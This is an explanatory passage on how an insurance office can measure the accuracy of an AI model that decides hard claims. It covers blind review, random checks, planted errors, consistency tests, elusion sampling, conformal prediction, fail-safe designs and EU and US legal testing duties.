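| Blind double review | Accuracy, if the reviewers can find the answer | Whether the model differs from officers more than they differ from each other |
| Random outcome checks | Accuracy without verification bias | Nothing |
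| Planted claims | Share of known errors that a reviewer or model catches | Nothing |
| Consistency tests | A minimum error rate | Whether irrelevant details change the decision |
| Elusion test | Errors among the claims the gate set aside | A rough count of disputes that the gate treated as clear |

### Blind double review

For a blind review, the office draws claims at random from those the model decided and removes the model's answer and explanation from each file. Two officers then decide each claim separately. Hiding the answer matters because people who see AI advice tend to shift their judgments towards it, as they did in the mammogram and trip-planning experiments.

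Suppose the officers agree on 150 of 200 claims, and the model matches them on 129 of those, or 86%. On the other 50, a model that can only pay or refuse must match one officer, so those claims can't count against it. On average, the model matches each officer on 77% of all claims, while the officers match each other on 75%. The model therefore disagrees with the officers about as often as a colleague would, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the model is right about the disputed claims.

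The manager may want a third officer to review the 21 claims on which the model contradicted both officers. If the third officer sides with the model on six of them, its score rises from 86% to 90%. But this check can only raise the score, because it leaves out claims on which the model and both officers may have made the same mistake. For a fair test, the third officer should also review a random sample of the 129 claims on which all three agreed, without being told which claims were disputed.

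The office should score its officers in the same way before it judges the model, because anyone's positive predictive value falls when the answer is rare. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that if the majority of officers would call 1% of claims fraudulent, and each officer has a 90% chance of matching the majority on any claim, only 8% of an officer's fraud flags will match the majority's view. A manager who didn't know this would think a model with the same 8% was terrible.

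At 30 minutes per review, blindly reviewing 200 claims twice takes 200 hours, more than a quarter of the time officers would need to decide the whole residue themselves. An office could spread the work over several months, as long as it doesn't change the model or the rules before the review is finished.

### Random outcome checks

If a fact could settle a claim, finding the fact is better than collecting opinions. The office can pick a random sample of claims as they arrive and investigate them regardless of the model's output. This prevents verification bias. The Begg-Greenes correction tries to remove that bias afterwards and depends on an assumption about the unchecked cases.

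The office doesn't have to check every kind of claim equally often. Suppose the model pays 1,000 claims, 100 of which look suspicious. The office investigates half of the suspicious ones and finds 20 frauds among 50. It also investigates one in 20 of the rest and finds one fraud among 45. Fraud makes up 22% of the investigated claims, but each suspicious claim stands for two and each ordinary one for 20:

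(20 × 2) + (1 × 20) = 60 frauds, or 6% of all paid claims

This works because every claim had some chance of being investigated and the office knows what that chance was. The estimate is still rough, since it would have been 4% if the office had found no fraud among the 45 ordinary claims and 8% if it had found two. Even if 100 random checks find no errors, the true error rate could be about 3%.

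Some outcomes are too costly or dangerous to check at random. A surgeon can't remove harmless-looking nodules from healthy people to test a classifier, but a hospital could follow a random group of patients more closely. An investigation also can't settle a dispute about reasonable care or show whether the necklace was in the drawer.

### Planted claims

An office can also test the model by mixing claims with known answers into the normal queue. If the office attaches a wrong recommendation to some of these claims, it can test the officers who review the model's work as well.

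Planted errors help estimate what share of a model's errors reviewers catch, which an override rate can't show. In the earlier fictional example, two offices each overrode 30 of 1,000 answers, but one had caught all its model's errors and the other only a tenth of them. Suppose each manager plants 50 wrong recommendations, and the careful officer catches all 50 while the inattentive one catches five. If all 30 overrides were justified, dividing them by the share of planted errors caught gives an estimate of 30 real errors in the first office and 300 in the second. The second estimate is very uncertain, because catching five of 50 is compatible with about 140 to 900 real errors, but even the low end would show that review isn't working.

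Handschuh and colleagues ran a small pilot study of a language model that reviews changes to a set of rules. They prepared 20 changes and planted one decision in each of ten that contradicted the stated reason for the change. The model reviewed each change three times. It found the planted error in 29 of 30 reviews and flagged nothing in 29 of the 30 reviews of clean changes. These are good results, but the changes were short and the errors were obvious. In another of their studies, models that reviewed a set of 64 rules detected a missing rule in only three of ten attempts. A high score on planted contradictions would therefore have been a poor guide to how well models detect omissions.

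Planting claims is cheap, as long as the office removes them before it pays anyone. The main weakness is that whoever plants a claim has to know the answer, so planted claims will usually be clearer than the real residue. An officer who catches every planted misreading may still accept bad judgments about reasonable care.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

Consistency tests need no answer key. The office takes a real claim, changes something irrelevant, such as the customer's name or the order of the documents, and runs the model again to see whether the answer changes. The test should use the format in which the model normally works, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that a test's format affects how often models appear to misjudge the urgency of a medical problem.

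When a claim has one right answer and the model's decision changes between the two versions, at least one of the decisions is wrong. So if the decision changes on 20% of pairs, the average error rate across the two versions is at least 10%. The true rate could be much higher, because the model can also be wrong on both versions. On a contested claim, as in the tests on split appeals, a changed decision shows a defect without proving either answer wrong.

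A model that refuses every claim would pass all of these tests. The office should therefore also change details that ought to affect the decision. Nobody can prove whether it is reasonable to leave a bicycle unlocked for two minutes, but nearly everyone would agree that one minute is no worse than two. If a model pays the two-minute claim and refuses an otherwise identical one-minute claim, even officers who disagree about whether to pay the two-minute claim can recognise the mistake. Such tests cost little more than the model calls, and running ten versions of 400 claims would probably cost less than one officer's daily wage.

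### What the gate set aside

None of these tests finds a claim that should have reached the model but didn't. Lawyers have long had a similar problem. In many lawsuits, each side must hand over the relevant documents from a huge collection, and software helps decide which ones lawyers read. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines *elusion* as the proportion of relevant documents among those nobody has reviewed. Lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of what the software set aside.

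*An Uncommon Task* (2022) describes how the organisers of the TREC Legal Track, a series of public tests of such software, sampled the "discard pile" because they couldn't read all of it. They cared most about *recall*, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, because legal requests often ask for "all" the evidence.

A sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules* notes that this led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399". But a sample of that size can leave recall very uncertain. Suppose a review finds 10,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000, and 12 of the 2,399 sampled from the discard pile are relevant. Estimated elusion is then 0.5%, which implies about 4,500 missed documents and recall of about 69%. The 95% confidence interval for elusion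 runs from 0.26% to 0.87%, so recall could be anywhere from 56% to 81%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) makes this objection. Such samples may reveal a major failure, but they can't guarantee that a search succeeded.

In legal discovery, the documents a search misses may often add nothing new. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) used modelling and two data sets to estimate the probability that missed documents contain facts or topics that the found ones lack. It was low even at moderate recall, since many documents repeat each other. This may reassure a judge who has to decide whether a search was good enough, but not an insurer, because each missed claim belongs to a different customer, who isn't helped when another is paid.

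The insurance office's discard pile is the 8,500 claims it decided by rule. Officers could reread 400 of them in about 27 hours. If they thought eight of these had needed judgment, the office would be missing about 170 such claims each month, with a plausible range of 75 to 330. A platform such as TikTok, which uses a lightweight router to discard most of its videos, could sample the discarded videos in the same way. The count is less precise when officers disagree about which claims need judgment, so two officers should read each claim separately.

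### Learning when to defer

A gate based on the model's confidence doesn't account for how likely the officer is to be right. A system that *learns to defer* estimates each one's chance of being right on a claim, and hands the claim to the officer if her advantage is large enough to justify her time. If the model had a 55% chance of being right and the officer 52%, the claim would stay with the model, even though its confidence is very low.

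To train such a system, the office needs past claims, each with the right answer, the model's answer and the officer's answer. For this kind of training, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves a link between doing well on its training objective and approaching the best possible policy for handing over cases. It doesn't prove that a neural network trained on limited data will reach that policy. The analysis also assumes that every training case has a label and that neither the cases nor the experts change after training.

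An expert's accuracy can change, for example when they get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) presents a system that uses an expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. It adapted better than earlier methods in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. An office could use the system for misread letters, because it can soon find out whether an officer was right. There is no such record for disputes about reasonable care. The office could use agreement with colleagues instead, but the system would then favor officers with conventional views.

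### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* offers a firmer guarantee by producing a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the office has 99 past claims with known answers and wants the set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The office could use the scoring method in *Conformal Cascade*, which runs a model several times on each case. An answer's score is the share of runs that did not give it, so answers the model gives often have low scores.

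The office lists the scores of the 99 right answers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its threshold. With *n* past claims and an accepted error rate of α, the position in the list is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. On a new claim, the office keeps every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. If 10 of 16 runs favour full payment, 4 favour partial payment and 2 favour refusal, the scores are 0.375, 0.75 and 0.875. With a threshold of 0.5, only full payment remains and the office can accept it. At 0.8, partial payment remains too, so the claim goes to an officer.

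The method works because the new claim comes from the same source as the old ones, so the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. At least 90 of those positions fall at or below the threshold. This holds even for a bad model, but a bad model will produce larger sets and send more claims to officers.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tested conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers, on legal cases. With a 90% target, one design's sets contained the right answer 91.3% of the time using Claude Opus and 92.1% using GPT-5.5. All the other designs and targets also met the guarantee. But one way of combining evidence rarely gave a single answer, and was wrong about three quarters of the time when it did. It still met its target because its sets in the remaining cases were large enough to contain the right answer nearly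 every time. Two better methods were right about 85% of the time when they gave a single answer, still below the 90% target. An office that acts only on single answers therefore can't assume they are as accurate as the overall guarantee.

### Why the guarantee can miss the residue

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the failures can pile up in one group. If the office sets a 95% target for all 10,000 claims, the sets may miss the right answer on 500 of them. All 500 could be among the 1,500 in the residue. In the worst case, the sets for the residue would contain the right answer only this often:

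1 − (0.05 ÷ 0.15) = 67%

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found a milder version of this in forecasts for people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. They predicted ranges for measurements such as brain changes and memory scores up to four years ahead. The ranges were meant to contain the true values 90% of the time, but in one group of patients they did so at only 83% of visits by people with the most severe symptoms. That figure is rough because it comes from 40 visits, but coverage fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points across the groups at high clinical risk that the study examined.

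The obvious remedy is to set the threshold using only residue cases, but this requires enough of them with known answers. With nine, using the highest score as the threshold gives 90% coverage on average, and a 95% target requires at least 19. With fewer than that, the textbook method keeps every possible answer, which meets the target but rules nothing out. Zhong and colleagues used the highest available score instead. For people with two copies of a high-risk gene, setting the range separately lowered coverage from 96% to 58%, against a target of 95%. The researchers brought coverage back to the target for nearly all high-risk groups by pooling data more efficiently and never letting a group's range become narrower than the general one.

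Cascades have the same difficulty at each stage. In *Conformal Cascade*, a system with two models and a 5% error rate at each can accept wrong answers on at most 10% of all questions. This bound limits errors among the questions that reach the larger model only if the 95% guarantee still holds after those questions are selected, which the paper says its method can't ensure. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns more generally that coverage on selected cases may be far below the stated rate. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops a method with the right kind of guarantee for a residue, one that applies to the selected cases themselves.

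An error rate can also hide poor performance on the hard cases if it is calculated over all cases. *ConfTriage* (2026), a system for judging lung nodules, reports errors separately for the cases it keeps and those it passes to a specialist model, but divides both counts by the total number of cases. If it passed on 15% of cases and the specialist model got 30% of those wrong, the reported error rate for them would be 4.5%. The two figures add up to the correct overall error rate, but neither is the error rate for the patients in its group.

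*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) chooses confidence thresholds for a smaller clinical model on one set of decisions and checks them on another, both overall and for each class of decision. The decisions the smaller model escalated were disproportionately those where it disagreed with the reference. This shows that the thresholds were working, but a hospital would still need to separately test whoever receives the escalated decisions.

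Contested cases need a different guarantee, because there is no single right answer for the set to contain. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) shows on invented data that treating majority votes as the answers produces sets that miss the true label far too often. It proposes a method that uses the full range of expert opinion instead. When officers split 60 to 40 on a claim, such a method should tend to keep both answers and hand the claim to a person. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the original version of this method guarantees only 80% coverage for a 90% target, and proposes one that guarantees the full 90%. Both versions cover only what experts would say, which may differ from what reasonable care requires.

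### Designs that need less checking

An organisation can rely less on measuring accuracy if it limits the damage a wrong answer does. Handschuh and colleagues describe a design called Fail-Safe Union for decisions such as releasing a payment. The possible outcomes, from loosest to strictest, are release, hold and block. The rules and the model each select an outcome, and the system applies the stricter one. If the model fails to answer, the system holds the payment.

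In a reported hackathon experiment, a small language model and a set of coded checks judged 500 artificial invoices, 300 of which should not have been paid. The model alone paid 178 of those 300 and the checks alone paid 89, but the combination paid none. The combination wrongly held seven of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with two for the model alone.

A second set of 600 bad invoices is a more realistic test, because the team ran it blind, before adding some of the checks. The model alone paid 337 of them, the checks alone paid 174, and the two combined paid 29. If their mistakes had been independent, the combination would have paid about 98. It did better because the model and the checks had different weaknesses, which is the main reason to use this design. Combining two models that share a misreading would help much less.

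This design holds more payments. Ten sources that each wrongly hold 2% of good invoices could together hold 18% of them. Handschuh and colleagues also advise against the design where the stricter outcome does harm, as when a system withholds an emergency call. For contested insurance claims, the strictest outcome should be a review by an officer, not a refusal. Otherwise, the office would always apply the harshest interpretation of "reasonable care" from any source.

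Turning recurring answers into rules also reduces checking. If the model settles 500 luggage claims a month in the same way, an officer can check one proposed rule instead of hundreds of separate answers. Before adopting the rule, she should run it on past claims and read every decision it would change. This works for contested claims too, but adopting a rule for those means choosing a policy rather than confirming a fact, so someone with the authority to set policy should make that choice and sign it.

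For the disputes that remain, the office can give specific reasons and a right of appeal, as Huang recommends for content moderation. Many people with a good complaint won't appeal, so the office could also recheck a random sample of refused claims.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most relevant testing duties, but they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The list includes AI that helps judges interpret facts and law, and AI used for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but probably not AI used for a home insurer's decisions about stolen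 bicycles.

The European Commission's *Article 9* will require companies that supply high-risk systems to test them before release, using measures and thresholds that are set in advance and suit the system's intended purpose. Both *Article 9* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* make testing in real-world conditions optional. Under the Commission's *Article 10*, test data must be sufficiently representative and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. The Commission's *Article 15* requires suppliers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use.

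None of these articles mentions a residue. If a provider sells a model specifically for claims that rules can't settle, mostly easy claims would be hard to defend as representative test data. The articles leave a larger gap when a provider tests a model on all kinds of claims and a customer then uses rules to settle the easy ones before they reach the model. The instructions could truthfully state an accuracy of 94%, although the model will be right on only 70% of the claims it receives.

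The customer is then partly responsible. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it and to keep any input data they control representative for the system's intended purpose. A regulator could argue that a gate that passes only disputes to the model breaks this rule if the provider meant the model for ordinary claims, but the article doesn't address this directly.

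The Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life after release. It doesn't specify a random sample, so a provider might rely largely on complaints and miss the errors nobody reports. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, and it could use them to ask for separate results on the residue. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

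American requirements are spread across agencies and states. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards, but this doesn't bind private companies. The closest equivalent for insurers is a model bulletin adopted in December 2023 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, an organisation of state regulators. The bulletin calls for insurers to validate and retest their AI systems, but it takes effect only in states that issue it.
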